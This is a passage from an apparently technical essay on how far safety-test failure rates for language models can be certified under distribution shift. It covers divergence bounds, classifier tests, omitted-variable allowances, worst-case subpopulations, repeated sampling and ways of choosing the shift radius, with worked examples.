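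The worst-case calculation for pass/fail tests also works for this divergence. In the running example, a radius of 0.1 nats would raise the 0.1% bound to about 27%. However, the calculation requires the divergence between the two distributions of texts, and a tester can measure only the divergence between two sets of clusters.

Estimating even a cluster-based divergence precisely takes a lot of data. For the other summary, which averages over the whole curve and lies between 0 and 1, Pillutla and colleagues show that the error from n texts and k clusters is of the order of

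√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k.

The first two terms come from sampling and the last from merging different texts into one cluster. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the best choice for 3,000 prompts is about 21 clusters, with a total error of about 0.14. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take around seven million prompts. The 1/k term holds only for a well-chosen set of clusters. As Pimentel and colleagues point out, such a set exists but there is no direct way to find it, and with ordinary clusters the error may be large.

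Dropping the embeddings doesn't solve the problem. When Pillutla and colleagues estimated the divergences without them, the results failed to reproduce known differences in text quality. Some of the transport distances they tried also failed.

### What a classifier can prove

A more direct approach, described by Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, is to train a classifier to tell the two collections apart. The tester labels each prompt as tested or deployed, trains the classifier on a random part of the combined set, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both collections come from the same distribution, the expected accuracy is 50%, and accuracy on 1,000 held-out prompts would exceed about 52.6% only about 5% of the time. The prompts that the classifier labels correctly with the most confidence also show the tester where the collections differ.

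The accuracy gives a lower bound on total variation. Let A be the set of prompts that the classifier labels as deployed. It is right about a share Q(A) of the deployed prompts and a share 1 − P(A) of the tested ones. The balanced accuracy a is the average of these two shares, so

Q(A) − P(A) = 2a − 1.

Total variation is the largest such difference over all sets of prompts, so

TV(P, Q) ≥ 2a − 1.

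Michel and Näf derive the same inequality in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) and note that it becomes an equality for the best possible classifier. The appendix to *Parallel Total Variation Distance Estimation with Neural Networks for Merging Over-Clusterings* (2019) also works out this relationship.

A total-variation certificate adds the radius to the failure rate, so its bound is large when a classifier can tell the two sets of prompts apart well. In the running example, if a classifier reaches a balanced accuracy of 60%, any total-variation set containing Q gives a bound of at least 20.1%. At 75%, the bound is at least 50.1%. The bound can stay below 5% only if no classifier has a balanced accuracy above about 52.5%. GPT-5.2 distinguished traditional safety tests from real traffic with a balanced accuracy of at least 96.8%. A total-variation certificate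 that extends results from such a test to real traffic therefore gives a bound of at least 93.6%, which is close to vacuous.

A classifier's ability to separate the collections doesn't mean that the model will fail more often, because the classifier picks up any difference that helps, including punctuation. It would probably score close to 100% on both of the new prompt templates that Salem and colleagues tried, although only one template did any harm.

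Accuracy on a finite sample also depends partly on chance, so for large samples Michel and Näf subtract a multiple of the standard error. With 1,000 held-out prompts from each collection and 60% accuracy on both, we can be 95% confident that the total variation is at least 16.4%, rather than the 20% the formula gives without this correction.

If a classifier can't distinguish two sets of prompts better than chance, that is only weak evidence that the sets are the same. Michel and Näf constructed a case in which 1% of the data in the new collection came from a different source. They trained a random forest, a standard type of classifier, to tell the two collections apart and applied it to 10,000 points from each. With the usual cutoff, which labels a point as new if the estimated probability is above 50%, accuracy was 49.9%. With a cutoff of 70%, the classifier flagged 75 points from the new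 collection and 13 from the other, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. If the 1% were prompts on which a language model always fails, a tester using the usual cutoff would have missed a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

A certificate requires an upper bound on the shift, but a classifier gives only a lower bound. A tester can therefore use a classifier to show that a radius is too small, but not that it is large enough.

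### What an embedding leaves out

Divergences on embeddings have the same one-sidedness, and a short proof shows why. Let h be the function that turns a text into its embedding. Several texts may share an embedding v. The density ratio of v is then the average of w(x) over those texts, weighted by their probabilities under P. An f-divergence averages a convex penalty φ over the density ratios, and for any convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

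φ(average of w) ≤ average of φ(w).

Averaging both sides over all embeddings yields the data-processing inequality,

D(h(Q), h(P)) ≤ D(Q, P),

where h(P) and h(Q) are the distributions of the embeddings. The divergence between embeddings never exceeds the divergence between texts. The same proof covers clusters, topic labels and the output of a classifier, since each of these is also a function of the text. For KL, Pimentel and colleagues give the exact gap. The divergence between texts equals the divergence between clusters plus the average divergence within the clusters, which MAUVE ignores.

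A divergence between clusters ignores changes within each cluster, and those changes can cause the entire rise in a model's failure rate. Suppose 10% of prompts ask about eating a wild mushroom, and a clustering puts "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" and "Is this mushroom unsafe to eat?" in the same cluster. Under P, 9.9% of all prompts use the first wording and 0.1% use the second. The model always fails on the second wording and never on anything else. If Q only swaps these two shares, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 9.9%, but the divergence between clusters is zero. A transport distance that depends only on cluster membership would also be zero.

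A small measured divergence is therefore reassuring only if any two prompts with the same embedding have the same failure probability. If so, the distribution of embeddings determines the failure rate, and the earlier worst-case formulas hold with the divergence between embeddings as the radius. If two tested prompts share an embedding but differ in failure probability, moving probability from one to the other changes the failure rate without changing the distribution of embeddings.

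Few systems meet the condition. A safety filter that takes only a prompt's embedding as input meets it for the rate at which it blocks prompts, but not for the rate at which it wrongly blocks them, because whether a prompt deserves blocking depends on the full text. A chatbot takes the full text as input, so even its refusal rate can vary between prompts with the same embedding.

If every text has a distinct embedding, the divergence between two sets of embeddings equals the divergence between the two sets of texts. The tester still has to compare collections in which almost every item occurs once. Estimation becomes possible only after some step merges different prompts, and the tester can then miss failures among the merged prompts.

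The inequality is more useful when a tester finds a large divergence between embeddings, in a sample big enough to rule out chance. The divergence between texts is then at least as large, so if the embedding divergence exceeds a given radius, the prompts lie outside that radius. The failure rate may still be unchanged.

### An allowance for what the embedding misses

In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) divide a shift into an observed component, which the representation of the text captures, and an unobserved component, which they try to quantify. A variable can be unobserved because the text never contained it, as with the writer's identity, or because the representation lost it.

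Their setting is common in practice: the tester has results for prompts from P but only the texts of prompts from Q. A standard adjustment uses the embeddings to predict the average loss on the new prompts. It then corrects the prediction using its errors on the old prompts, weighted by the density ratios of their embeddings. With enough data, the adjusted estimate is right if the embedding contains everything relevant. If it doesn't, the estimate is off by at most

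ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

| Quantity | Meaning | Can the tester estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| σ² (fidelity) | Mean squared error when predicting the loss from the embedding | Yes |
| ν² (overlap) | Mean squared density ratio of the embeddings | Yes |
| C_Y² | Share of σ² that the omitted variables would explain | No |
| C_D² | Increase in the mean squared density ratio if it included the omitted variables, as a share of ν² | No |
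| ρ | Correlation between what the omitted variables add to the predicted loss and what they add to the density ratio | No |

All the averages are over prompts from P. The paper defines ρ as the square of this correlation, but the bound should use the correlation itself, since squaring it would make the allowance too small. One of the paper's formulas also adds the allowance to the estimate that uses all the variables. That estimate would already be correct, so the allowance should be added to the adjusted estimate instead.

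The result extends the earlier formula for drift, in which the failure rate changes by the covariance between the density ratio and the failure probability. Adjusting for the embedding removes the part of this covariance that the embedding explains. The remaining error is the covariance between the parts of the failure probability and the density ratio that the embedding doesn't explain. It equals their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, C_Y · σ and C_D · ν. The error is zero if the omitted variables are irrelevant to the loss, or if they have the same distribution under P and Q given the embedding.

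The overlap ν² is 1 plus the chi-square divergence between the embeddings. The product C_D² · ν² is the chi-square divergence between the full sets of variables minus the one between the embeddings, which is the difference between the two sides of the data-processing inequality.

In the running example, the model always fails on a group of prompts that makes up one prompt in a thousand, and this group becomes twenty times as common. If the embedding contains no information about the group, the distribution of embeddings stays the same, ν is 1, and the adjusted estimate remains at 0.1%. The omitted variable, membership of the group, explains all the failures, so C_Y and ρ are both 1. C_D is about 0.6, and σ is about 0.032. The allowance is therefore 1.9 percentage points, and the bound is 2.0%, which equals the true failure rate. But to calculate this bound, the tester must know C_D, and therefore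 how much more common the hidden group has become.

The framework also assumes that the density ratio over the full text and all outside variables is finite, so it still does not cover prompts that P could never have produced.

### Choosing the numbers nobody can measure

Lin and colleagues suggest benchmarking the three unknown quantities against something the tester can observe. One way is to use a richer representation in place of the full set of variables. They used detailed embeddings from the language model MPNet and calculated how much these add to a simple representation based on word categories. If no richer representation is available, the tester can delete some features from the current one and measure how much difference that makes.

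These comparisons give plausible values but no upper limit. MPNet may miss the same distinctions as the simpler representation, and neither contains facts from outside the text. Deleting known features shows how much those features matter, but the omitted variables could matter more. A certificate that uses a benchmarked value holds only if the real omissions are no stronger than the simulated ones.

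If results from the new distribution are available, one can use them to work out which differences matter. Lin and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MATH-Perturb, which contains altered versions of them. The simple alterations change details such as the numbers but keep the reasoning, and the hard ones change the reasoning a problem requires. They used six text representations, from word lists to GPT-4.1 itself, to predict performance on the altered problems from results on the originals.

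The standard adjustment was too optimistic for both kinds of alteration, and more so for the hard ones. The team increased the product ρ · C_Y · C_D until the bound met the true performance, which took a much larger value for the hard problems than for the simple ones. For most of the weaker representations, ν² was close to 1 on the hard problems, which corresponds to a chi-square divergence near zero, so these representations barely captured a change that made the problems harder for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's own representation showed a much larger shift and needed the smallest product. Empath, a representation based on word lists, produced a large negative ν². An average of squares cannot be negative, so the estimate had failed.

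This is good evidence that adjusting for embeddings can leave a real loss of performance unexplained. It doesn't test whether the bound can predict that loss, because a large enough allowance will cover any gap. The altered problems were also new texts, so the assumption of finite density ratios is doubtful. The team expected GPT-4.1 to have seen MATH but not MATH-Perturb during training, and an embedding of a problem's wording doesn't record that difference.

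Lin and colleagues also trained simple linear models to do well in the worst case that the bound allows. In a partly artificial test with Amazon reviews, they created the labels from ten known features of the text, then hid some of them at random, 100 times. They therefore knew the true strength of the omitted variables, and their models' advantage over the standard adjustment grew with that strength.

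Two tests on real labels required trying a range of values for the product of the three unknowns. One used EmoBank, a collection of sentences that readers rated from negative to positive. The model learned from sentences whose writers meant them to be positive, then predicted the ratings of negative ones. The improvement over the standard adjustment was greatest when the product was about 0.8. The other test moved a hate-speech detector from Reddit to another social network, Gab, and the best value was about 0.06. Larger values made both models worse.

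Lin and colleagues infer that much more of the shift was unobserved in EmoBank than in the hate-speech data. If the running example showed no visible change in the embeddings, a tester would get a bound of 0.29% using the hate-speech value and 2.6% using the EmoBank value.

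## Can the guarantee be limited to shifts in topic, language or user group?

When a product reaches a new audience, its developer can often name what will change, such as more questions in Portuguese, more older users or more requests for images. An f-divergence set lets the adversary reweight prompts individually, including in ways that no change of audience would produce. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses a narrower set. The tester chooses attributes Z, such as topic, language and the user's age, and the adversary may change only how common each value of Z is. The mix of prompts within each value of Z must stay as it was in the test.

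### The worst subpopulation of a given size

A distribution Q counts as a subpopulation with a share of at least α if P is a mixture of Q and some other distribution Q′:

P = a · Q + (1 − a) · Q′, with a ≥ α.

Since Q′ can't be negative, α · Q can't exceed P, so no value of Z is more than 1/α times as common under Q as under P. Conversely, any distribution of Z that meets this bound is a possible Q. The ambiguity set therefore consists of all density ratios w(Z) that lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1 under P. Like a radius, α controls the size of the set, but a smaller α makes the set larger.

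Let μ(Z) be the average loss among prompts with a given Z. The adversary chooses the weights w(Z) to maximize the average of w(Z) · μ(Z). It gives the maximum weight, 1/α, to the values of Z with the highest average losses until these make up a share α of P, and gives the rest no weight. The worst case is therefore the average loss over that share of the prompts. This quantity is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) in finance, where it describes the average loss on the worst days.

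The usual formula for CVaR follows in one line. Because the weights average 1, any number η satisfies

E[w · μ] = η + E[w · (μ − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) · E[max(μ − η, 0)].

The inequality holds because w is at most 1/α where μ is above η, and where μ is below η, a positive weight only lowers the average. The two sides are equal if η is the loss that separates the worst share α from the rest and the adversary uses the weights just described. The worst case, W(α), is therefore the minimum of the right-hand side over η.

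In the running example, suppose first that Z contains everything about a case, including the response. Then μ is 0 or 1, and the adversary can put as many failures as will fit into its subpopulation. The worst-case failure rate is min(1, 0.1%/α), which is 1% for a tenth of the prompts, 10% for a hundredth and 100% for a thousandth. The same formula applies to a launch in Brazil. If 2% of the tested prompts were in Portuguese, the failure rate on those prompts is at most 0.1%/0.02, or 5%.

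Suppose Z records only which of ten equally common topics a prompt belongs to. No topic can become more than ten times as common, because at ten times its original share it would make up all of the traffic. The bound therefore stays at 1% for every mix of topics, even if α is a hundredth or a thousandth, and the tester needs no new data to claim it. The true worst case may be lower. If the model fails 0.05% of the time in nine topics and 0.55% of the time in the tenth, no mix of topics can raise its failure rate above 0.55%.

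A tester can also fix the highest acceptable loss instead of α, and look for α*, the smallest share at which W(α) stays within that limit. A low α* means that even small subpopulations have an acceptable loss. With an acceptable failure rate of 1%, α* in the running example is at most 10% if the adversary may reweight anything, and zero if it may reweight only the ten topics, because every mix of topics is then acceptable.

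### Estimating the worst case when Z takes many values

If Z combines age, language, topic and the length of the prompt, most combinations appear in the log once or never. The log records the loss on each prompt but not μ(Z), the average loss for prompts like it. Li and colleagues estimate the worst case in two stages. They use part of the data to train a predictor of the loss from Z, which can be any machine-learning model. They then apply it to the rest of the data, compute the CVaR of the predicted losses, and add a correction:

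correction = average of (1/α) · (actual loss − predicted loss) over the held-out data, counting only prompts in the predicted worst share.

Finally, they swap the parts of the data so that every prompt is used in both stages, and average the results. The correction lets the estimate's error shrink at the usual rate, in proportion to 1/√n, even if the loss predictor's error shrinks more slowly.

If the cut-off selects exactly a share α of the held-out prompts, the predictions cancel out and the estimate is the average actual loss on the prompts that the predictor ranked worst. Those prompts are only one subpopulation of share α, and another may have a higher average loss, so a predictor that ranks prompts badly makes the tested model look safer than it is. The theorem behind the confidence interval rules this out by assuming that the predictor's largest error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3),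 which a tester can't verify from the log.

The two-stage method also needs failures to learn from. If 3,000 prompts produce none, it predicts zero for every prompt and returns a worst-case failure rate of zero with a zero-width confidence interval. The simple bound p/α is a better choice for rare failures. The two-stage method suits graded losses, or failures common enough to predict.

### Choosing a classifier for later images

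Li and colleagues' largest experiment tested whether worst-case estimates from old satellite images could be used to pick the model that did best on later ones. The images came from the Functional Map of the World collection and show 62 kinds of buildings and land use. The experiment compared four models. One was a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. The other three were trained on ImageNet and then on the satellite images. Two of these were the same network, DenseNet, trained with different objectives: ERM, the ordinary one, and IRM, which penalises features that work differently in different settings.

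The team estimated W(α) on 11,483 images taken in 2013 or earlier, which the models had not trained on. Z contained all the metadata, including place, year and cloud cover. A second version of Z also included the correct label. The team then tested the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Accuracy (loss), up to 2013 | Accuracy (loss), 2016–2018 | Accuracy (loss), Africa, 2016–2018 |
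|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61% (2.78) | 56% (2.84) | 38% (3.08) |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% (2.78) | 53% (3.50) | 33% (5.41) |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% (2.44) | 51% (2.94) | 31% (4.46) |
| DPN-68 | 61% (2.75) | 53% (3.55) | 31% (5.61) |

A developer choosing by average loss on the old images would have picked DenseNet IRM. But CLIP did better on the worst-case estimates, by a margin that grew as α fell, and it performed best on the later images. Its loss there was slightly lower than DenseNet IRM's overall and much lower in Africa, where all the models were least accurate.

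This is encouraging, but it is one comparison of four models, and the team included CLIP because earlier work had found it robust. None of the old images came from 2016 to 2018, so no subpopulation of the old data includes those values of Z. The estimates predicted the models' ranking but guaranteed nothing about the later years.

### Two models with the same certificate

How much a shift can raise a model's failure rate depends on how its failures are distributed over prompts. Suppose model A fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt, while model B always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others. A test with one response per prompt can't distinguish them, so their certificates are identical however large the sample is.

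Under any covariate shift to a distribution Q, model A's failure rate is Σ Q(x) · 0.1% = 0.1%. Model B's failure rate reaches 100% if users send only the prompts on which it fails. The table compares the two models and includes the case where the adversary can change only the shares of ten equally common topics and all of B's failures are in one topic.

| Smallest subpopulation allowed | Model A, any reweighting | Model B, any reweighting | Model B, reweighting topics only |
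|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| A hundredth | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| A thousandth | 0.1% | 100% | 1% |

The bound 0.1%/α is thus exact for model B, but a thousand times too high for model A when the share α is a thousandth. A tester who could show that a model resembles A could make a much stronger claim.

### What repeated sampling reveals

Drawing several responses to each prompt can distinguish the two models. With ten responses to each of 3,000 prompts, each model fails about 30 times on average. Model A's failures are spread over about 30 different prompts, with hardly any prompt failing twice, while Model B's come from about three prompts that fail all ten times.

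Even two responses per prompt help. If they are independent, the probability that both fail is the average of f(x)², which equals R(P)² + Var(f). That probability is one in a million for model A and one in a thousand for model B. Var(f) is also the variance in the earlier chi-square bound, so the pairs let a tester estimate how much a shift of a given size could raise the failure rate. BEAVER gets similar information from token probabilities without repeated sampling.

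Repeating the same prompts doesn't replace testing new ones, though. There is a 5% chance that 3,000 prompts include none of those on which model B fails, and then even a thousand responses to each would look perfect. A 95% certificate based on 3,000 different prompts therefore can't exclude model B, no matter how often the tester repeats them. If a test of 30,000 different prompts finds none on which the model always fails, the 95% upper limit on the share of such prompts is 0.01%.

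In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) applied repeated sampling to GPT-4o and three smaller models. The roughly 225 prompts came from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of about 45 risk categories. Broadwater began with three responses per prompt at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should nearly always pick its most probable token. For 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three responses failed, while several prompts failed all three times.

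These figures give a rough check on whether real models are more like A or B. The worst of the four failed in 31.9% of its responses, yet roughly two-thirds of its prompts had no failures. That share would have been about 32% (0.681³) if every prompt had failed equally often, and 68% if each prompt had either always failed or never failed. This model was therefore very close to B, but it ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness in the responses and so favours this result. A model running at a higher temperature may be closer to A.

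Broadwater next drew 100 responses per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Some prompts that had passed with three responses now failed occasionally, as the model alternated between refusing and complying. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 responses. Failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores. So these models fall between A and B, since some prompts always fail and others fail occasionally.

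Broadwater also reports that estimated failure probabilities rose with the number of responses, and concludes that small samples underestimate the risk. Independent sampling can't produce such a rise on average, because the expected share of failures is the same in three responses as in a hundred. More responses do raise the share of prompts that have failed at least once. The estimates are also too coarse for the failure rates in the running example, because a prompt with no failures in a hundred responses could still have a failure rate of about 3%.

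### Certifying named groups

The simplest way to restrict a guarantee is to name the groups in advance and certify each one. If R(g) is the failure rate in group g and no group's rate exceeds b, then no mix of the groups can exceed b either, since

R(Q) = Σ Q(g) · R(g) ≤ b.

Group DRO, a training method, uses the same set of mixtures. The tester doesn't have to choose α but must collect enough prompts from every group. With ten topics, a union bound requires 99.5% confidence for each. In the running example, 300 clean prompts per topic then give a bound of 1.8%, which is worse than the 1% already implied by the overall result.

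Separate bounds become worthwhile once the test has found failures. Suppose there were 30 failures in the 3,000 prompts, three in each of the ten topics. The overall bound would be about 1.36%, which allows a failure rate of up to 13.6% in any one topic. Bounding each topic separately lowers that to 3.6%. To certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% in every topic, the tester would need about 5,300 prompts per topic, or 53,000 in all, with no failures.

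A list of groups can also miss combinations. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more between combinations of age and race than between ages or races alone. Their approach includes every combination that makes up at least a share α of the data, without anyone having to name it.

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, took a middle course with overlapping groups. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people and sorted these people into 77 groups, each defined by one or two attributes such as sex. They then adjusted the models' confidence scores so that, for example, 80% of the claims with a score of 80% would be true. In one setting with Llama, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points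 overall and 24 in the worst group. An adjustment that took group membership into account reduced the worst-group gap to about 8 points.

### Group guarantees for language models

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) uses a theorem that connects group guarantees to ambiguity sets. The method samples several answers to a question and returns a set that should contain a correct one with, say, 95% probability. This guarantee holds after reweighting the prompts by any non-negative linear combination of prompt features that the user chooses. Each combination, scaled to average 1, is a density ratio, so the chosen features determine the ambiguity set.

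The set contains only P if the sole feature is a constant, and every mix of the groups if there is one indicator feature per group. A guarantee for all possible weightings would have to hold for every individual prompt, which earlier work has proved impossible from a finite sample without further assumptions.

In a test on grade-school maths problems with Llama-3-8B, a single threshold met the 95% target on average but reached only 79.9% in the worst of five difficulty groups. Ye and colleagues' method raised the worst group to 88.5% and halved the average size of the answer sets. The remaining shortfall doesn't contradict the theorem, because the weightings in this experiment were quadratic functions of a difficulty score, and membership of a single group isn't such a function.

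*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each group. Its method splits a response into claims and deletes the doubtful ones, aiming to leave no false claims in a chosen share of each group's responses. With a target of 80% on medical questions, an earlier method with one threshold for all groups reached 84% in the group with the lowest risk of false claims and 73% in the group with the highest. The new method reached 79% to 80% in all three risk groups.

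Separate thresholds can also keep the error rate within its limit when the mix of groups changes. Salem and colleagues tested them on the same shift towards harder questions, where a single threshold had exceeded its 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds, the error rate never exceeded the limit for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it did in 11% of trials for Gemma-3-4B.

Salem and colleagues' full method adds a union bound over the groups and a fallback for questions that a group's own threshold rejects. Without a shift, Qwen3-4B answered 48% of questions under this method, compared with 85% under a single threshold. But when the team tightened the single threshold until the model answered equally few questions, that threshold protected the worst group about as well. Most of the protection therefore came from answering fewer questions, and the team needed the group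 data to determine how many fewer. The method requires enough data in each group, so they dropped groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples. They expect this rule to remove most of the smallest groups when a dataset is divided finely.

### New groups and changes within a group

The 5% bound for Brazil depends on two assumptions, which apply both to named groups and to subpopulations defined on Z. The first is that the test included Portuguese prompts. If it included no Danish prompts, the tester can't say anything about a launch in Denmark without assuming that the model behaves similarly in Danish and in some tested language. The second is that Brazilian users ask the same things, in the same proportions, as the people who wrote in Portuguese during the test. If those people were mostly language students in the United States, the bound doesn't apply. A new prompt template also breaks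 this second assumption, because it changes the prompts in every group even though the topics stay the same.

Noh and colleagues measured the effect of a change within groups by putting easier medical questions in the calibration set and harder ones in the test set, while keeping the same three risk groups. With a target of 90%, the share of responses without false claims fell to 85%, 82% and 88% in the three groups. With a target of 80%, it fell to between 65% and 77%. Each group had its own threshold, but that threshold was based on easier questions than those in the test set.

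Accuracy can vary widely within a topic even before any shift. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied a predictor of whether Qwen3-8B's answers are correct, calibrated separately for each topic. When the predictor gave a confidence of 70% to 80% on computer-security questions, 74.7% of the answers were right, so it looked accurate. But only 50.0% were right when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% otherwise. These figures imply that the model had considered several plausible answers in about 39% of cases. If that share rose to 70% in new security questions, accuracy would fall to about 62% without any change in the mix of topics.

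Fedorova and colleagues then supplemented the topic groups with groups based on the model's reasoning. This reduced the predictor's mean squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% across four sets of questions. Testers can also add attributes to Z as they discover hidden differences. But each addition lets the adversary pick out worse subpopulations, and with enough attributes the worst case can rise back to 0.1%/α.

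## How large should the ambiguity set be?

Even after we name the groups that may change, every ambiguity set needs a number that limits how much they may change. This number may be a radius, a smallest share α or a limit on a topic's growth, and the certificate depends heavily on it. From the same 3,000 clean prompts, a KL radius of 0.1 nats gives a worst-case failure rate of 3.75%, and a radius of 1 nat gives 22%. The prompts can't show which radius is right, because they contain no information about what users will ask next year.

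### Sampling error and real change

Papers on DRO use "radius" for two quantities. A statistical radius allows for the chance difference between a sample and the distribution it came from, so it shrinks as the sample grows. A shift radius allows for a real change in the prompts and stays the same no matter how many prompts the tester samples.

The Clopper-Pearson bound already contains a statistical radius. If n prompts produce no failure, the 95% bound p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which we can rewrite as

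−ln(1 − p) = ln(20)/n.

The left side is the KL divergence of a distribution with no failures from one with failure rate p. The statistical radius is therefore about 3/n, or 0.001 nats for 3,000 prompts and 0.0001 for 30,000. If the tester wants to cover a shift of 0.1 nats, the radius is 0.1 nats for both sample sizes.

Sampling error and distribution shift are easy to confuse because so much of the theory is about sampling error. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most existing guarantees for DRO require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. DRO then protects against overfitting rather than against a shift of any fixed size. A developer who set the radius with such a formula would cover smaller and smaller shifts as they tested more prompts. Lamb and colleagues' certificates for safety judges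 do not cover any change of distribution, so their shift radius is zero.

For transport distances, even the statistical radius can be too large to use. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that with n samples in d dimensions, the radius shrinks only like n^(−1/d), and that this rate can't be improved in general. A thousand times as many prompts would halve the radius in ten dimensions, but reduce it by less than 1% in the 768 dimensions of a typical text embedding.

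A KL set centred on the sample contains only reweightings of the 3,000 tested prompts, so it leaves out P, which includes many prompts the tester didn't draw. If none of the 3,000 failed, no reweighting of them contains a failure, so the worst-case failure rate is zero at every radius. The certificates in the running example avoid this by first bounding the failure rate under P and then allowing for a shift.

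The shift radius cannot be calculated from n alone. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) call choosing the radius "not purely a statistical problem", because it also depends on how much risk the decision maker will accept. They say the same about choosing the ambiguity set itself.

### Estimating the radius from variation in the data

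In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) estimate the shift radius from the test data. They reason that if parts of the current data differ from each other by some amount, future data could differ from current data by as much. Their method produces conformal prediction sets with a target coverage, such as 95%.

The method represents each input as a vector and picks directions in that space, either at random or by regressing the model's error scores on the inputs. Along each direction, it finds the slice of the data where the prediction sets miss the true label most often. Each slice must hold a minimum share of the data (a third in one experiment). The method then raises the score threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger, until the worst slice reaches 95% coverage. If the directions are random, the worst slice must reach that coverage along most of them, such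 as 95%. Finally, the method finds the largest f-divergence radius that the new threshold can cover.

This radius measures how much coverage changes on the slices rather than how far the slices are from the full set. A slice with a third of the data has a chi-square divergence of 2 from the full set, but if its coverage is nearly the same as the full set's, the estimated radius will be close to zero.

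The team tested the method on new versions of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Other researchers had built these versions by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. Sets with an estimated radius consistently covered more images without being much larger, however the team chose the directions.

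In another experiment, the team fixed the chi-square radius at 0.01 and reweighted nine small datasets. On five of them, average coverage stayed above the 95% target even though the actual divergences, which ranged from 0.02 to 3.65, put all five shifts outside the set. These shifts did little harm because they didn't put more weight on the cases the model got wrong. So good coverage after a shift doesn't show that the radius was large enough to contain the shift.

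A tester could slice prompts by topic, length or embedding in the same way, provided the loss is graded. If the test is pass/fail and the model passes every prompt, every slice has a failure rate of zero and the tester has no variation to learn from. Cauchois and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic and leave the right level of robustness as an open question. The method's main weakness for prompts is that it uses data from a single period. A sample from July contains few questions about schoolwork, so no large slice of it will resemble September's prompts.

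With logs from several periods or user groups, a tester can measure past shifts directly. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius at a high quantile of past errors in forecasting the next period. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tries a grid of radii and checks how often each radius's bound held on batches of held-out data. For a chatbot, this would mean computing a certificate from each month's prompts and checking it against the next month's failures.

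The batches have to be large for that check to work. A model that fails in 0.5% of conversations has a 22% chance of no failures in 300, so a certificate of 0.1% would often seem to hold when it didn't.

### Stating the limit as a policy

Alternatively, a developer can choose and state which changes the certificate will cover. Suppose it covers changes in which no topic's share of prompts grows more than fivefold and the mix of prompts within each topic stays the same. Every density ratio is then at most 5, so the bound in the running example is 5 × 0.1% = 0.5%. The same bound applies to any subpopulation that makes up at least a fifth of the original prompts.

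The limit of five is a condition of the guarantee rather than a forecast, so if a topic exceeds it, the developer has to test again. Anyone with access to the traffic can check topic shares, but nobody can directly check whether the full texts are within 0.1 nats of P.

The limits can also differ between topics. Blanchet and colleagues describe a comparable idea from finance, in which the adversary is penalised less for changing an asset's returns if option prices imply that the asset will be volatile. A developer about to launch an image tool might allow for a tenfold increase in image requests but only a twofold increase in tax questions. From the clean sample alone, the bound would then be 1%, because all the failures could be among the image requests. Extra tests on image requests could lower the bound.

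Such a policy depends on how the developer divides prompts into topics. With broad topics, a fivefold limit is easy to keep, but the assumption that nothing changes within a topic is less plausible. Splitting "health" into fifty narrower topics makes that assumption safer, but one of them could easily grow fivefold after a single news story.

### Reporting the shift that breaks the guarantee

A developer who can't justify a radius can turn the question around. They fix the highest acceptable failure rate and report the smallest shift that could exceed it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this quantity the system's stability. For an acceptable average loss y, it is

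I(y) = min KL(Q, P), over all Q with an average loss of at least y.

They argue that people can judge a tolerable loss from experience but have little sense of what a given number of nats means. The previous section's α* inverts subpopulation bounds in the same way.

Suppose the acceptable failure rate in the running example is 1%. The worst-case formulas for a pass/fail test, solved for the radius, give breaking points of 0.009 in total variation, about 0.014 nats in KL and about 0.081 in chi-square. The calculation again starts from the 95% upper bound of 0.1%, so with 95% confidence, no smaller shift can push the failure rate above 1%. A tester shouldn't insert the observed losses into the formula, as Namkoong and colleagues' estimator does, because a sample with no failures would then have an infinite breaking point.

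Their main test on real data used a health survey of low-income Americans. They trained three models on data from 2015 to predict whether a person had recently visited a doctor. The models had almost the same error rates, between 14.9% and 15.3%. They then computed how far the distribution of ten core variables, such as employment and health status, would have to shift before the error rate reached 44%. The required shift was 0.64 nats for a gradient-boosted model, 0.71 for a random forest and 0.97 for logistic regression.

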